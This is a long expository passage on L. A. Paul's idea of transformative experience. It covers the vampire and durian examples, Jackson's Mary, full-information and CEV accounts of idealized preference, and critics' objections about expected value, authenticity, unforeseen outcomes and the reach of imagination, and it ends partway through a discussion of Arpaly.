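# Transformative experience and the limits of knowing what future lives would feel like

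## Experiences that must be had to be known, and preferences that are idealized

In her 2014 book *Transformative Experience*, the philosopher L. A. Paul uses the phrase for an experience that teaches a person something she could learn only by having an experience of that kind, and that also changes her core preferences or her point of view. Becoming a parent is the usual example, and others are going to war, emigrating and religious conversion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, the idea's two main forerunners are David Lewis, who wrote about what only experience can teach, and Edna Ullmann-Margalit, who argued in 2006 that some big decisions fall outside the ordinary standards of rational choice because they tend to change the person who makes them. Paul combined these two ideas. People naturally make large decisions by asking what their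 lives would be like afterwards, but she holds that nobody can do this rationally for some of the largest decisions.

An older idea in philosophy seems to offer a way around the difficulty. What a person wants is often a poor guide to what would be good for her, because she may be ignorant or confused. What she would want if she knew more and reasoned better might be a better guide. Whether this idea helps with the difficulty depends on what kind of ignorance she has.

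### The vampire's invitation

*Becoming a Vampire*, the first chapter of Paul's (2014) book, introduces the problem through an imagined choice. A woman has one chance to become a vampire. The bite is painless and its effects are permanent. She would gain new senses and immortal strength, but she would have to drink blood and avoid the sun. All her friends, whose interests and lives used to resemble hers, have already become vampires and are delighted. They assure her that modern vampires feed on cows and chickens, and they say that life has a purpose it never had before. But they give up trying to explain why, telling her that she is a mere human and "you have to be a vampire to know what it's like."

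A human deciding whether to become a vampire cannot rely on the testimony of friends who have already done so, though asking people with experience is normally sensible. Their reports do not convey how their lives feel, so she cannot compare life as a vampire with life as a human. Their enthusiasm also comes from preferences they acquired by becoming vampires. It is good evidence about what vampires like, but what she, as a human, has reason to want is a different matter. Paul (2019), in *Précis of “Transformative Experience”*, adds the possibility that the bite itself distorts the desires of those who receive it. The friends' agreement does not help much, because we would expect it both if the life were wonderful and if the bite made everyone think so.

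Paul accepts that testimony carries information and that a sensible person would listen to it. She also accepts that the woman could decide on impersonal grounds, such as how people in general respond to the change. But Paul objects that such a decision leaves out what the woman wanted to consider, which is what the change would be like for her.

### New knowledge and new preferences

The story involves two different changes, and one can happen without the other. Paul calls an experience *epistemically transformative* when it teaches a person something she could not have learned without having an experience of that kind. In her talk *The Transformative Experience* (2014), she gives the example of a traveler at breakfast in Thailand who is choosing between pineapple, which she knows and likes, and durian, which she has never eaten. Some people call durian the king of fruits, others compare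 it to a sewer or a dead rat, and even people with trained palates disagree. These descriptions can't teach her what durian tastes like, so she doesn't yet prefer either taste to the other and can't choose on that basis. The choice matters little, and she may as well flip a coin. After one mouthful she knows what durian tastes like, but she is otherwise unchanged.

Whether an experience is new in this sense depends on the person, so someone who grew up eating durian learns nothing of this kind from eating another one. Comparisons work only for a listener who has already had the right experiences. Paul (2015), in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, borrows Lewis's example that hearing that Vegemite, an Australian yeast spread, tastes a bit like the British spread Marmite is useful only to someone who has eaten Marmite. Paul illustrates the same limit with color by suggesting that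 readers try to describe today's sky without using a color word.

An experience is *personally transformative* when it substantially changes a person's core preferences or point of view. She is still, strictly speaking, the same person, but she cares about different things or understands herself differently. Paul thinks that in the cases that interest her, the new knowledge brings about the new preferences. Once someone knows what an experience is like, she can imagine situations that involve it, and what she discovers by doing so may change her values. Whether the changes generally happen in that order is an empirical question, which a survey of the field in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science lists as unsettled. They might happen together instead.

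Paul reserves the phrase *transformative experience* for experiences that both teach a person something she could not have learned without having them and change what she cares about. Her central case is having a first child. A new parent learns what it is like to physically carry and bear a child, to feel exhaustion and strong emotion together, and above all to be attached to one particular child, who does not exist when the parent is deciding. Looking after a niece teaches someone how to change a diaper but, in Paul's view, not what it is like to have a child of her own. New parents also often find that they care less about their careers or their evenings out, and some say they have become different people. Paul accepts that some parents change little and that some feel despair where they expected joy, but she argues that a person cannot find out in advance which kind of parent she would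 be.

Parenthood is a contestable example, since most adults have at least been around children. Paul's talk gives a clearer one, a man deaf from birth who is considering a cochlear implant. He has never heard anything, so neither his past experience nor further thought can tell him what sound is like. He has also built much of his life around the Deaf community, and hearing would probably change how he lives and whom he lives among.

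### What Mary learns

Philosophers call the thing he lacks *what-it's-like knowledge*, meaning knowledge of how an experience feels to the person having it, as opposed to facts about it. The standard illustration is a thought experiment about a scientist called Mary. In Jackson's (1986) *What Mary Didn't Know*, Mary has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. She has learned every physical fact about the world from black-and-white books and television, including all of a completed physics and neurophysiology. She can say exactly what happens in the eye and brain of somebody looking at a ripe tomato. Then she leaves the room and sees one. Jackson thinks it obvious that she then learns what it is like to see red.

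Jackson wanted to refute physicalism, the thesis that the world is entirely physical. He argued that if Mary knew every physical fact and still had something to learn, then some facts are not physical. Only one step in this argument matters here. Jackson considers whether a cleverer Mary could have worked out what seeing red is like from what she already knew, without leaving her room, and he finds this very hard to believe. He claims only that Mary did not know what seeing red was like, not that she could not have imagined it.

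David Lewis, a physicalist, agreed that Mary gains something but denied that it is a fact. In *Postscript to "Mad Pain and Martian Pain"* (1983), Lewis argues that knowing what an experience is like consists in the abilities to recognize the experience when it comes again, to imagine it, and to predict one's own behavior by imagining it. For example, someone who has tasted Vegemite can predict quite reliably whether he would take a second helping of Vegemite ice cream. Lewis credits Laurence Nemirow with working out this reply in detail. *What Experience Teaches* (1988), Lewis's fuller treatment, adds the ability to remember the experience.

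Lewis illustrates the proposal with a machine that has two parts. One part stores sentences and reasons with them. The other makes a template of any pattern placed in front of it and uses the template to recognize that pattern later. If the machine receives a complete description of a pattern it has never been shown, it has all the information about the pattern but no template, because it makes templates only from exposure. Lewis suggests that human beings may be rather like this machine.

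Jackson grants that Mary acquires abilities, but doubts that they are all she acquires. In his example, after seeing the tomato she recalls a lecture on skepticism about other minds and begins to wonder whether she really knows what tomatoes look like to other people. Her abilities stay the same while she goes back and forth, so Jackson argues that she must be wondering whether she has learned a fact about others. He admits that this is not a proof, and the dispute is still open.

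Paul does not take a side on whether Mary lacked a fact or an ability, and her argument does not depend on the answer. A person who wants to choose between lives by how they would feel needs whatever Mary lacked in the room. If Mary lacked a fact, the chooser lacks a fact of the same kind. If Mary lacked an ability, the chooser cannot properly imagine the new life and, going by Lewis's own list of abilities, cannot use imagination to predict whether she would want more of it. Either way, she cannot assign a value to how the new life would feel, which upsets the usual calculation of an option's expected value.

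The choice of reading affects what might remedy the lack. On Lewis's view, what-it's-like knowledge is not information, so giving a person every fact there is would not help her imagine the new life. When Lewis sets out the argument he means to answer, he allows that a person might come to know the taste of Vegemite without eating any if someone artificially produced the same experience in him, or counterfeit traces of it, though lessons would still not be enough.

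Mary also differs from ordinary people in how well she might predict her own feelings. A woman wondering whether to have a child does not know whether she will be elated or miserable. Jackson's Mary, with her complete neuroscience, might be able to predict that red will delight her, as Paul concedes in a footnote. But Paul argues that even if Mary were certain she would feel joy, she would not know what it is like to feel that joy while seeing red, or how intense it would be. Better science could therefore close part of the gap in knowledge, perhaps a large part. An improved version of an actual person would be much closer to Jackson's Mary than to the prospective parent.

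### Improving a preference

To *idealize* a preference is to ask what a person would prefer if her information or reasoning were better in some specified way. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, uses the example of a thirsty man who reaches for a glass of poison, thinking it is water. When he learns what is in the glass and stops wanting it, it seems obvious that the information has improved his preference. Few people would call it meddling if a friend knocked the glass out of his hand, even though the friend would be acting on his idealized preference and against his actual one.

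In another of Loeb's examples, a philosopher dreams of becoming a lifeguard until he learns that lifeguards earn even less than philosophers do. He can look up the salary, but presumably he was also drawn by what the days on the beach would be like, which he can't learn from a salary figure.

Several philosophers have built theories of well-being on cases of this kind. On a *full-information account*, what is good for a person is what she would want, or what she would want for her actual self, if she were fully informed. Being fully informed generally includes knowing what each possible life would be like to live. This requirement makes no difference for the man with the glass, but the woman with the vampire friends can't meet it before she chooses, because she would have to become a vampire to know what being one is like.

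*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposes that the designers of an extremely powerful AI give it the goal of idealizing the preferences of humanity at large and acting on the result. Coherent extrapolated volition, usually shortened to CEV, is roughly what we would want if, among other things, we "knew more" and "thought faster", were closer to the people we wish to be, and had matured further in one another's company. The AI would act where these extrapolated wishes agree. Yudkowsky illustrates "knew more" with a man named Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks there is a diamond in it, but the diamond is in box B. Fred has decided on box A, but in Yudkowsky's terms his *volition* is for box B, since he would ask for that box if he knew where the diamond was. "Thought faster" covers a person who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate rig of ropes and sticks, but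 who would see and prefer a simpler way after another week on the problem. Yudkowsky extends the phrase to include thinking better.

A single sentence gives Fred the information he is missing, and after hearing it he still wants a diamond. The thirsty man likewise still wants a drink and still wants to live. But nothing the vampires tell their friend can supply the knowledge she is missing. If she gets it as they did, by becoming a vampire, she will assess it with a vampire's preferences, and a human who disliked the idea beforehand may reasonably ask why those preferences should decide the matter. It is also unclear whether thinking faster would help her, if Jackson is right that Mary could not have worked out by reasoning what seeing red is like.

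Someone deciding whether to become a vampire can learn beforehand that she will have to avoid the sun forever, and she may care about daylight enough to refuse for that reason alone. It is harder to say whether better information and reasoning can tell her how to value a life when she cannot know beforehand what it would feel like and it would change what she values.

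## Why the value of an unfamiliar life is hard to calculate in advance

Decision theory's best-known rule for choosing under uncertainty is to take the option with the highest expected value. To calculate an option's expected value, a person judges how good and how likely each possible outcome is, multiplies the two figures for each outcome and adds up the results. Hardly anyone does these sums before having a child, but Paul thinks that careful people do something like them in their heads and would like to do them well. She argues that in a transformative choice they can't judge how good the unfamiliar outcome would be, so they lack a figure the calculation needs.

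### The argument step by step

Villiger (2024), in a survey article also titled *Transformative Experience*, sets out Paul's reasoning in detail. In outline it goes as follows:

1. To choose rationally, a person compares the expected values of her options, so she needs a value for each possible outcome.
2. The outcomes of large life choices have subjective value, which is the value they have because of what it is like for her to live them.
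3. She finds an outcome's subjective value by imagining the outcome from the inside.
4. She cannot imagine an outcome from the inside if it involves a kind of experience she has never had.
5. She therefore cannot assign a subjective value, or an overall value, to an epistemically transformative outcome.
6. She therefore has no expected value for the option that may lead to it, and cannot rank that option against the others.

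Subjective value covers more than pleasure and pain. Bykvist (2015), in a review of Paul's book, explains that it can also come from rich experiences that combine beliefs, emotions and desires. A parent awake at four in the morning may be miserable with tiredness and still value how that stretch of life feels as a whole.

Paul does not think that people who have children are being foolish. If a person cannot rank her options, rational choice does not apply to her decision, but *Transformative Decisions* (Reuter and Messerli, 2018) distinguishes this from being irrational. In her 2014 talk, Paul says that for someone who has never eaten durian, the value of tasting it is in a certain sense "not defined". An undefined value, unlike an unknown one, cannot be estimated, and much of the dispute is about which description is right.

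Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, object that the argument would apply to far too many decisions. Suppose that Mary, the scientist who grew up without color, has left her room and someone asks her on a date. Accepting would carry a small chance of her one day becoming a parent. If she can't put a value on parenthood, even a tiny chance of it prevents her from calculating the expected value of accepting. Almost anything a person does might lead to some new experience, so decision theory could guide hardly any decisions.

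Paul now concentrates on decisions where the stakes are high, people's reports conflict and the chooser's core preferences may change. This makes her argument easier to defend, but each of these features would make a decision hard even if the experience were familiar. Dougherty and colleagues suspect that these features account for all of the difficulty.

### Whether people consult their values at all

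Villiger identifies three assumptions in Paul's argument. The first is that values and degrees of confidence are real mental states that people use when they deliberate. The second is that subjective value is central to the choices Paul discusses. The third is that a person must learn that value by mentally simulating the outcome, which requires earlier experience of the same kind. Critics have challenged all three.

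Many economists and decision theorists work out a person's values from her preferences, rather than treating them as things she looks up in her own mind. If her preferences are consistent (for example, if she prefers A to B and B to C, she also prefers A to C), a theorist can assign numbers called utilities to the outcomes so that she always prefers the option with the highest expected utility. These numbers summarize her preferences, and she need never have thought about them. On this approach, a woman who wants a child acts rationally in having one as long as that preference is consistent with her others.

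Villiger traces objections of this sort to Isaacs (2020) and Khan (2021), who both hold that Paul's version of decision theory is not the standard one. According to Isaacs, people in standard decision theory choose by their current preferences and don't need to inspect their utilities, so a transformative choice is just a choice made under a lot of uncertainty.

Paul's argument also depends on using the theory to guide deliberation. Some theorists use it only to evaluate the choice a person makes. Villiger gives the example of someone who resolves to try for a child if it rains on her next birthday. This is a silly way to decide, but if having a child maximizes her expected utility, she has chosen rationally by the evaluative standard.

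Friedman (2015) concludes in *Epistemically Transformative Experience* that decision theory does not itself create the predicament Paul describes. The theory lets people act on almost any consistent set of preferences, whatever their source. Paul adds the requirement that the preferences rest on information about the outcomes. Friedman has some sympathy with this requirement. If an ice cream company announces two flavors called Abracadabra and Zoolander, and someone prefers one without any idea what is in either, something does seem wrong with her preference.

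Isaacs's reply therefore works well for a woman who already knows that she wants a child, but it does little for the woman Paul has in mind, who is still trying to decide. As Friedman notes, decision theory gives no recommendation to someone without determinate preferences.

### Not knowing a value as ordinary uncertainty

The undecided woman may still be able to do the calculation. People often have to act without knowing how much they will like something, so they consider how likely they are to like it. Bykvist argues that she can treat a transformative choice in the same way. Without knowing how much her future self will like being a parent, she can still assign a reasonable degree of confidence to each possibility. *The Value of Risk in Transformative Experience* discusses the philosopher Richard Pettigrew's formal version of this reply, known as the fine-graining response. It replaces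 the single outcome "becoming a parent", whose value is unknown, with several narrower ones, such as "becoming a parent and finding it wonderful", whose descriptions fix their values.

Suppose the woman values her life without a child at 10, on a scale of her own. She doesn't know what parenthood would be worth to her. She thinks there is a probability of 0.6 that it would be worth +40, a probability of 0.3 that it would be worth 0, and a probability of 0.1 that it would be worth −80. The expected value of parenthood is then

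(0.6 × 40) + (0.3 × 0) + (0.1 × −80) = 24 + 0 − 8 = 16.

Since 16 is more than 10, she should have the child. She has reached this answer without knowing what any of the three kinds of parenthood would feel like.

If the worst outcome is instead worth −300 and everything else stays the same, the expected value of parenthood becomes 24 + 0 − 30 = −6, and she should remain childless. The two options would tie if the worst outcome were worth −140. Small changes in the probabilities can matter just as much. If she values the worst outcome at −80 again but shifts 0.05 of probability to it from the best outcome, the expected value of parenthood falls from 16 to 10, and she has no reason to prefer either option.

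The woman can do the calculation, and Paul is wrong if she means that it can't include a value nobody has experienced. But the woman can't tell from the arithmetic whether her worst outcome should be −80 or −300. Paul requires people to base their values and probabilities on sufficient evidence, and Paul's worry can be restated as a doubt about where the woman would get that evidence. A related worry is that the unknown feel of the new life might be good or bad enough to outweigh everything the woman knows about it.

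Dougherty and colleagues distinguish two kinds of ignorance that Paul's examples tend to combine. A person looking at a gray sky may not know whether she will walk home wet or dry, but she knows what both are like. Nobody knows what it is like for a bat to find an insect by echolocation, even if there is only one way it can feel. A prospective parent is ignorant in both ways. Decision theory is meant for people who don't know which outcome they will get, so the first kind of ignorance is no objection to using it. Paul needs to show that the second kind stops a person from giving the outcomes reasonable values.

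### The mystery box

Dougherty and colleagues argue that a person can rationally choose an experience without knowing what it would be like. They imagine a free fairground attraction called the "Mystery Closet", where visitors have an experience that almost none of them has had before. Thousands of people have gone in, and all of them say they greatly valued it. Mary has no idea what happens inside, and the experience would be epistemically transformative for her, but she has excellent evidence that she would value it. It seems obvious that she can rationally go in.

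How an experience feels is different from how much somebody values it. Mary may like the taste of sugar better than salt while her prison guard prefers salt, even if each tastes the same to both of them. If value depends on the person's response, Mary can have evidence about the value of an experience without knowing how it feels. Bykvist makes the same point about vampires. To know that a vampire's life would have this sort of value for her, a woman needs to know what she would like as a vampire, and she might know that without knowing how being a vampire feels.

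This kind of evidence doesn't have to be unanimous. In a simplified version of Paul's durian example, half of those who try the fruit quite like it and half find it slightly nauseating. Dougherty and colleagues say that Mary should give each possibility a probability of 0.5, and that her choice then depends on how she feels about risk.

Paul has agreed, in correspondence with Dougherty and colleagues, that Mary can rationally accept what people tell her in both the closet and the simplified durian case. She thinks the special problem arises when people value the same kind of outcome very differently. According to Friedman, she also accepts that someone who has never been attacked by a shark can rationally prefer not to be. Such a person might conceivably find being mauled ecstatic, but nobody takes that possibility seriously, and Friedman asks why we should take similar possibilities more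 seriously when the choice is about having a child. A fair answer is that parents do disagree about parenthood, but then the difficulty comes mainly from their disagreement rather than from the newness of the experience.

An experience's novelty still makes its value somewhat harder to predict, because it removes one way people normally deal with conflicting reports. If half of a restaurant's customers love a very spicy dish, someone who has eaten spicy food can guess which half she would belong to. Bykvist grants that first-hand knowledge of an experience may be one source of evidence about how a person will respond to it, although he thinks rough findings from social science are better than nothing. How much imagination, similar experiences and other people's reports can make up for a lack of first-hand knowledge is partly an empirical question.

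The closet example is less help to the woman whose friends have become vampires. Visitors to the fair presumably leave the closet wanting much the same things as before, so a newcomer can treat their enthusiasm as evidence about what someone like her would value. The vampires' preferences have changed, and the closet example doesn't solve that problem.

### Whether an unknown feel can outweigh everything known

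A prospective parent may know whether her partner wants a child, whether they can afford one and whether it fits the life she has planned. Paul doubts that this can settle the matter, because she doesn't yet know how being a parent will feel, and the experience could be good or bad enough to far outweigh these considerations.

Reuter and Messerli work out when this could happen. They imagine a woman deciding whether to have a child who gives 40 percent of the weight to what her partner wants, 35 percent to money and 25 percent to how parenthood would feel. For each consideration, she divides one point between having a child and not having one, according to how far it favors each. Her partner very much wants a child, so she gives that full point to having one. Their finances are middling, so she splits the point for money equally. She does not know how to divide the point for how parenthood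 would feel.

From what she knows, having a child scores (0.4 × 1) + (0.35 × 0.5) = 0.575, while remaining childless scores 0.175. How parenthood feels accounts for a quarter of the total, so it could add at most 0.25 to either score. Even if it counted entirely in favor of remaining childless, that option would reach only 0.425, so she can rationally have the child without knowing how parenthood would feel.

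The result changes if she cares more about how each life would feel. Suppose she gives this half of the weight and splits the rest equally between her partner's wishes and money. What she knows still favors having a child, by 0.375 to 0.125, but the unknown half would reverse the order if the feel of the two lives favored childlessness by more than three to one. Reuter and Messerli argue more generally that the less weight people give to subjective value, the more likely it is that they can make a transformative choice rationally.

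Paul could object that the woman's scale gives the feel of parenthood a fixed share of the decision, so she has already settled how much difference it can make. If she suspects that parenthood might be more wonderful or more terrible than anything she has known, she may doubt that 25 percent is the right share. Villiger, who has defended Paul on this point, thinks an unknown subjective value can always outweigh the values a person can assess beforehand.

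But how much an extreme outcome changes the expected value also depends on its probability. In the earlier example, an outcome worth −300 with a probability of one in a thousand would lower the expected value of parenthood by only 0.3. To lower it as much as the original −80 did with a probability of one in ten, the outcome would have to be worth −8,000. The unknown feel of an experience can dominate the calculation if the woman has reason to think that extreme outcomes are fairly likely, or if she has too little evidence to put a sensible limit on how extreme they are. The vampire's invitation may be such a case. This is harder to believe about parenthood, because billions of people have been parents and have left a good deal of evidence about how it goes wrong.

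Other critics question whether people care about the feel of a life as much as Paul supposes. Bykvist and Stefánsson (2017), in *Epistemic Transformation and Rational Choice*, argue that the problem arises only for people who care about what an experience is like above all other values. Villiger's survey calls these people "texture fetishists". Someone else could decide to become a doctor because the work is worthwhile, or refuse to become a vampire because she thinks it wrong, without knowing how either life feels. Villiger also cites Antti Kauppinen, who thinks subjective value is generally irrelevant to such choices. Kauppinen would have people choose something objectively valuable that builds on what they have already done and fits their commitments.

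Paul accepts that such choices can be rational. She mentions people who have a child because they need an heir or more hands on the farm, but sets these cases aside. She claims that people in affluent Western societies ordinarily treat the decision as a personal one, in which a central concern is what the life would be like for them. Reuter and Messerli tested this claim in a series of studies of how people weigh transformative decisions, and found that what the outcome would be like was one consideration among several, and often a minor one.

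These findings count against the idea that most people deciding whether to have a child are in Paul's predicament, but they don't rule out that some are. For someone with enough money, a willing partner and no strong moral views on the matter, the main consideration left may be how her life would feel.

### Authentic choices

Paul has another reason for thinking that evidence from other people cannot make up for a person's own lack of experience. She describes a woman, Sally, who has always believed that having a child would make her happy and fulfilled. Sally then learns of research suggesting that she would be better off without children, and for that reason alone decides not to have any. Paul finds this bizarre and thinks that Sally has given up her autonomy to be rational. She wants people to make such choices authentically, meaning from their own point of view and with an imaginative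 grasp of the lives they are choosing between. In Friedman's reconstruction, Paul therefore concludes that a person facing a new kind of experience can't choose both rationally and authentically.

According to Villiger, Paul would not count a person's choice as authentic even if she miraculously knew the subjective value of a future life without having simulated it. If an all-knowing adviser told Sally that parenthood would be worth exactly 40 to her, she would no longer be uncertain, but she would be deciding based on a number she could not connect with any life she could imagine.

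Bykvist sees nothing bizarre in what Sally does. If she wanted a child because she expected it to make her happy, and she learns that it probably won't, she is still pursuing happiness when she changes her mind. He thinks Paul must be picturing a different Sally, who has no preference of her own and stays childless because a social scientist told her to. That Sally does hand control of her life to someone else, but obeying a scientist goes well beyond using evidence.

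Dougherty and colleagues think that Paul conflates two ways in which a decision can be first-personal. A person can reach it by imagining herself in the situation, or she can aim to satisfy her own desires. They find it plausible that authenticity requires the second, but they see no connection between authenticity and the first. Someone who enters the Mystery Closet because of what other visitors have said is trying to satisfy her own desires, and nothing about her choice seems inauthentic.

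Khan, whose objection Villiger also reports, points out that Paul's accounts of rational and authentic preferences both require imaginative acquaintance with the outcomes. If so, Sally's original wish for a child was no more authentic than her later decision, because she had never had a child and could not have imagined having one in the way Paul requires. She therefore had no authentic preference for the research to replace with an inauthentic one.

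These replies are convincing about Sally's happiness. Paul has a stronger point when she says that Sally may learn little from a survey of many parents about how she in particular would respond. But that objection is to the quality of the evidence, and better evidence would answer it. Villiger believes that a choice can be both rational and authentic in Paul's sense if the person reflects on her past and present desires and listens to those who have had the experience.

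### Outcomes missing from the list

The calculation so far has assumed that the woman can say what might happen, even if she cannot say how it would feel, but she may not be able to do either. In *Transformative Experience, Awareness Growth, and the Limits of Rational Planning*, Steele and Stefánsson (2022) connect Paul's problem with the more general problem of choosing rationally when one's list of possible outcomes may be incomplete. Decision theorists and economists have been working for decades on *awareness growth*, in which a person comes to consider possibilities missing from her earlier list.

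Transformative experience differs from ordinary learning because it can introduce possibilities a person had never considered. Someone who hears a weather forecast revises her estimate of the chance of getting wet, a possibility she already had in mind. Someone who becomes a vampire might find that she has concerns for which she had no words as a human, and to which she had therefore not assigned even a low probability.

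One response is to add a line to the list for "something I haven't thought of". Suppose the prospective parent gives this a probability of 0.1 and scales down her other probabilities to make room. The outcomes she has thought of now contribute 0.9 × 16, or 14.4, to the expected value of parenthood, and the new line contributes a tenth of whatever the unforeseen outcome is worth. Parenthood still beats childlessness only if that outcome is worth more than −44. But she can't describe the outcome, so she can't judge how likely that is by thinking about it or by asking people who have lived through it. At best she can consider how often the surprises in her life have been good, which may be a poor guide to a life very unlike the one she has had.

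If the woman widened the range of values in her original list (+40, 0 and −80) far enough, it would cover even outcomes she has never thought of, since any outcome must have some value. A defender of the ordinary calculation might therefore say that she doesn't need an extra line. But she would still lack good grounds for the new probabilities. She presumably arrived at a probability of 0.1 for the worst value by considering particular things that could go wrong, such as illness or the end of her marriage, so outcomes that had not occurred to her played no part in that estimate.

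A person who expects her list to be incomplete has some reason to prefer options she can reverse. This is sensible advice about moving abroad, but it would count against every permanent choice, including parenthood. Villiger reports that Marcus Arvan instead thinks people should accept that they can plan their lives only up to a point, and should build the resilience to cope with what they did not foresee.

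### Choosing in order to find out

Paul's solution in *Becoming a Vampire* is to choose according to "whether we want to discover who we'll become". The woman with the vampire friends would ask whether she wants to find out what life as a vampire is like, rather than whether she would enjoy it. Paul thinks this discovery has a value of its own, called revelatory value, whether the life turns out to be good or bad. The woman can therefore weigh the discovery against her present life without knowing how being a vampire feels. If she doesn't want to find out, she can rationally stay human.

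The value of discovery is a natural basis for deciding whether to taste a durian, where the worst likely result is an unpleasant taste. Bykvist (2019), in *Paul's Reconfiguration of Decision-problems in the Light of Transformative Experiences*, finds an important grain of truth in Paul's proposal for cases like this, where someone tries a new taste in a safe setting. He is more doubtful about life choices in general. In his earlier review, he says that many normal people, himself included, do not care what it feels like to make such discoveries, and he does not think this makes them irrational. In Reuter and Messerli's studies, people based their decisions mainly on the value of discovery only when the choice was whether to become a vampire.

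Villiger writes that the proposal has found little favor, and reports three objections. One applies Paul's earlier reasoning to her own proposal. Paul refuses to let moral or financial considerations settle a transformative choice because the unknown feel of the new life might outweigh them, but it might equally outweigh the value of discovery. If the woman thinks that finding out about vampires is worth 20 to her, but being one is worth −300, the discovery won't make up for the life that follows. According to Villiger, Paul has given no reason why the value of discovery, unlike other values, couldn't be outweighed.

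It is also unclear what kind of value discovery has. If a discovery is valuable because of how it feels to make it, its value is subjective, and the woman can't know it until she has become a vampire. If it is valuable because it widens her range of experience, whatever that feels like, she can assess its value beforehand. But then it belongs with the moral and financial considerations, which Paul says are not enough to make a transformative choice rational.

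Finally, the proposal doesn't help someone choose between two unfamiliar lives. A young woman deciding whether to enter a convent or start a family may want very much to know what each life is like. She can live only one, but she would discover something new whichever she chose, so her wish to find out is a reason for either choice.

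## How far imagination, similar experiences and reports can fill the gap

A prospective parent who wants to work out the expected value of having a child can draw on any similar experiences she has had, try to imagine being a parent, and ask people who have children. Paul doubts that any of this can tell her what being a parent is like.

Mary could learn that she would value the Mystery Closet without learning what was inside it. Similarly, a woman with a reliable forecast that she will rate her happiness as a parent at 7 out of 9 would have a figure for the calculation, but she would not know from it how being a parent feels. Psychologists have mostly tested forecasts of happiness or enjoyment, so their results bear more on whether she can do the calculation than on whether she can know that feeling in advance.

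### Experiences that resemble parenthood

Some of Paul's critics point out that few people come to parenthood with no relevant experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several versions of this reply. Elizabeth Harman mentions people who helped to bring up a much younger sibling or watched a close friend become a parent. Meena Krishnamurthy argues that people can know what it is like to have a child from similar types of experience, such as babysitting or raising a cat. Nathaniel Sharadin notes that new parents are usually short of sleep and money. How parenthood feels depends partly on such facts, and many people without children already know what it is like to be short of both.

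A woman who puts these pieces together has a partial picture of parenthood. Marcus Arvan, in the International Encyclopedia of Ethics (2020), calls this a "silver standard" of knowledge, which might be enough for a rational and reasonably authentic choice even though the "gold standard" of knowing everything about the experience is out of reach. But this picture may show the hardships of parenthood more clearly than the rewards, because tiredness and tight budgets are easier to experience in advance than attachment to one's own child.

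Paul replied to Harman that someone with close enough experience might indeed have known beforehand what becoming a parent is like. In that case, Paul says, having her own child did not transform her in the relevant sense, because the transformation had happened earlier. This reply preserves the claim that nobody can know beforehand what a transformative experience is like, but only by making it true by definition. It also limits Paul's claim about parenthood to some prospective parents, and leaves open how many. A woman who helped to bring up her brother can't easily tell whether that experience was close enough, since the obvious way to check is to have a child.

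A person may not know what an experience will be like even if she has had one of the same kind before. According to *Familiar transformative experiences* (2023), it can still transform her, because her outlook and social surroundings now let her appreciate parts of it that she previously missed.

Zimmerman and Ullman (2020) have a more general model of how people judge unfamiliar things. People sort experiences into kinds, and those kinds into broader kinds, and predict a new experience from the nearest ones they know. For example, someone who has eaten green and red grapes doesn't know how a yellow one tastes, but she can reasonably expect it to be something like the others. If she had never eaten a grape, she could fall back on what she knows about fruit.

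Suppose she has rated every grape she has eaten between 6 and 8 out of 10, and every other fruit between 2 and 9. She can expect to rate the yellow grape about 7, and an unfamiliar fruit that isn't a grape anywhere from 2 to 9. Her forecast is less precise for broader kinds of fruit, but she can still make one. She can forecast how much she will like the fruit this way, but not what it will taste like.

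The forecast can also go wrong if the new thing is unlike most others of its kind. Someone who predicted the taste of durian from other fruits, such as apples and pears, would be badly surprised. For parenthood, it isn't clear which kind to base the forecast on. A woman might think of it as a form of love, a long and demanding project or a loss of freedom, and each would lead her to a different forecast.

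She could also compare this choice with other large changes she has been through, a suggestion the International Encyclopedia of Ethics attributes to John Collins. If she disliked the idea of changing careers and of moving abroad, and still disliked both changes afterwards, she may conclude that she is "neophobic", meaning that she tends not to like new experiences of that sort, and treat parenthood as another case. Unlike the experiences of other parents, this evidence is about her. But most people have made only a few such changes, and a dislike of new jobs may be a poor guide to how someone would respond to a new baby.

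### Imagination as a skill

Paul's critics also think that people can use imagination to go beyond what they have experienced. In *What Imagination Teaches*, Kind (2018) describes what she calls *imaginative scaffolding*, in which a person adds to, takes away from or alters experiences she remembers. A hiker who has walked other desert trails and seen pictures of an oasis can use it to work out what a new trail to an oasis would be like. Paul would agree about the hiker, but Kind makes the more controversial claim that imagining parenthood is mostly a harder task of the same sort.

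She supports this by questioning whether there is a clear class of fundamentally new experiences. People who climb Mount Everest often say it changed their lives in ways they could not have understood beforehand. But an experienced mountaineer has already climbed dangerous peaks, used oxygen and pushed herself to her limits. Her climb is a new kind of experience only if climbing Everest counts as its own kind, and by that standard eating each new strawberry would be a new kind of experience too.

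Parental love is the part of parenthood that seems hardest to imagine, but Kind points out that most people have loved parents, friends, partners or pets. Although these kinds of love differ, she sees no reason to think that someone who knows several of them is in principle unable to imagine another. If most people fail, they may just be bad at imagining. The animal scientist Temple Grandin, by contrast, designs cattle-handling equipment by taking a cow's point of view and test-running the equipment in her head. Handlers doubted her unusual designs, but the equipment worked as she had predicted. Kind suspects that most prospective parents spend a few minutes at most trying to imagine parental love before deciding that they can't. By comparison, her son practiced a trick serve at table tennis hundreds of times, perhaps thousands, before he could do it one time in three.

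Kind's comparison with other skills also raises a problem. Her son could see where the ball went, and Grandin could see how the cattle behaved. A childless woman who practices imagining parental love gets no such correction, so it is hard to see how she would improve or know that she had. She could test her imagination on other feelings, such as by imagining life with a dog before getting one. If she was usually right, that would be some evidence that she could also imagine parenthood, though the feelings might differ too much for her skill to carry over.

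Kind mentions that a few people in her audiences had seriously tried to imagine parental love before having children, and that all of them said they had got it roughly right. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because they already knew what parental love felt like when they recalled what they had imagined, and that knowledge could easily have changed their memory.

### Missing details and misplaced confidence

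Nomy Arpaly agrees with Kind that people's ignorance of other lives need not involve lacking a special kind of knowledge that only experience can provide. But she has a much lower opinion of imagination, and argues in *What is It Like to Have a Crappy Imagination* that it is very limited and that people trust it far too much.

Imagination falls short partly because people don't think of the relevant details. Arpaly has read that a poor child in America can fail a course because her parents can't afford crayons, or later because she doesn't have enough gas to drive to the library. A person from a richer family would understand either fact at once if told, but she would probably never think of it herself. Someone missing hundreds of such facts may feel that she knows as little about what it is like to be poor as about what it is like to be a bat, although each missing fact is ordinary information.

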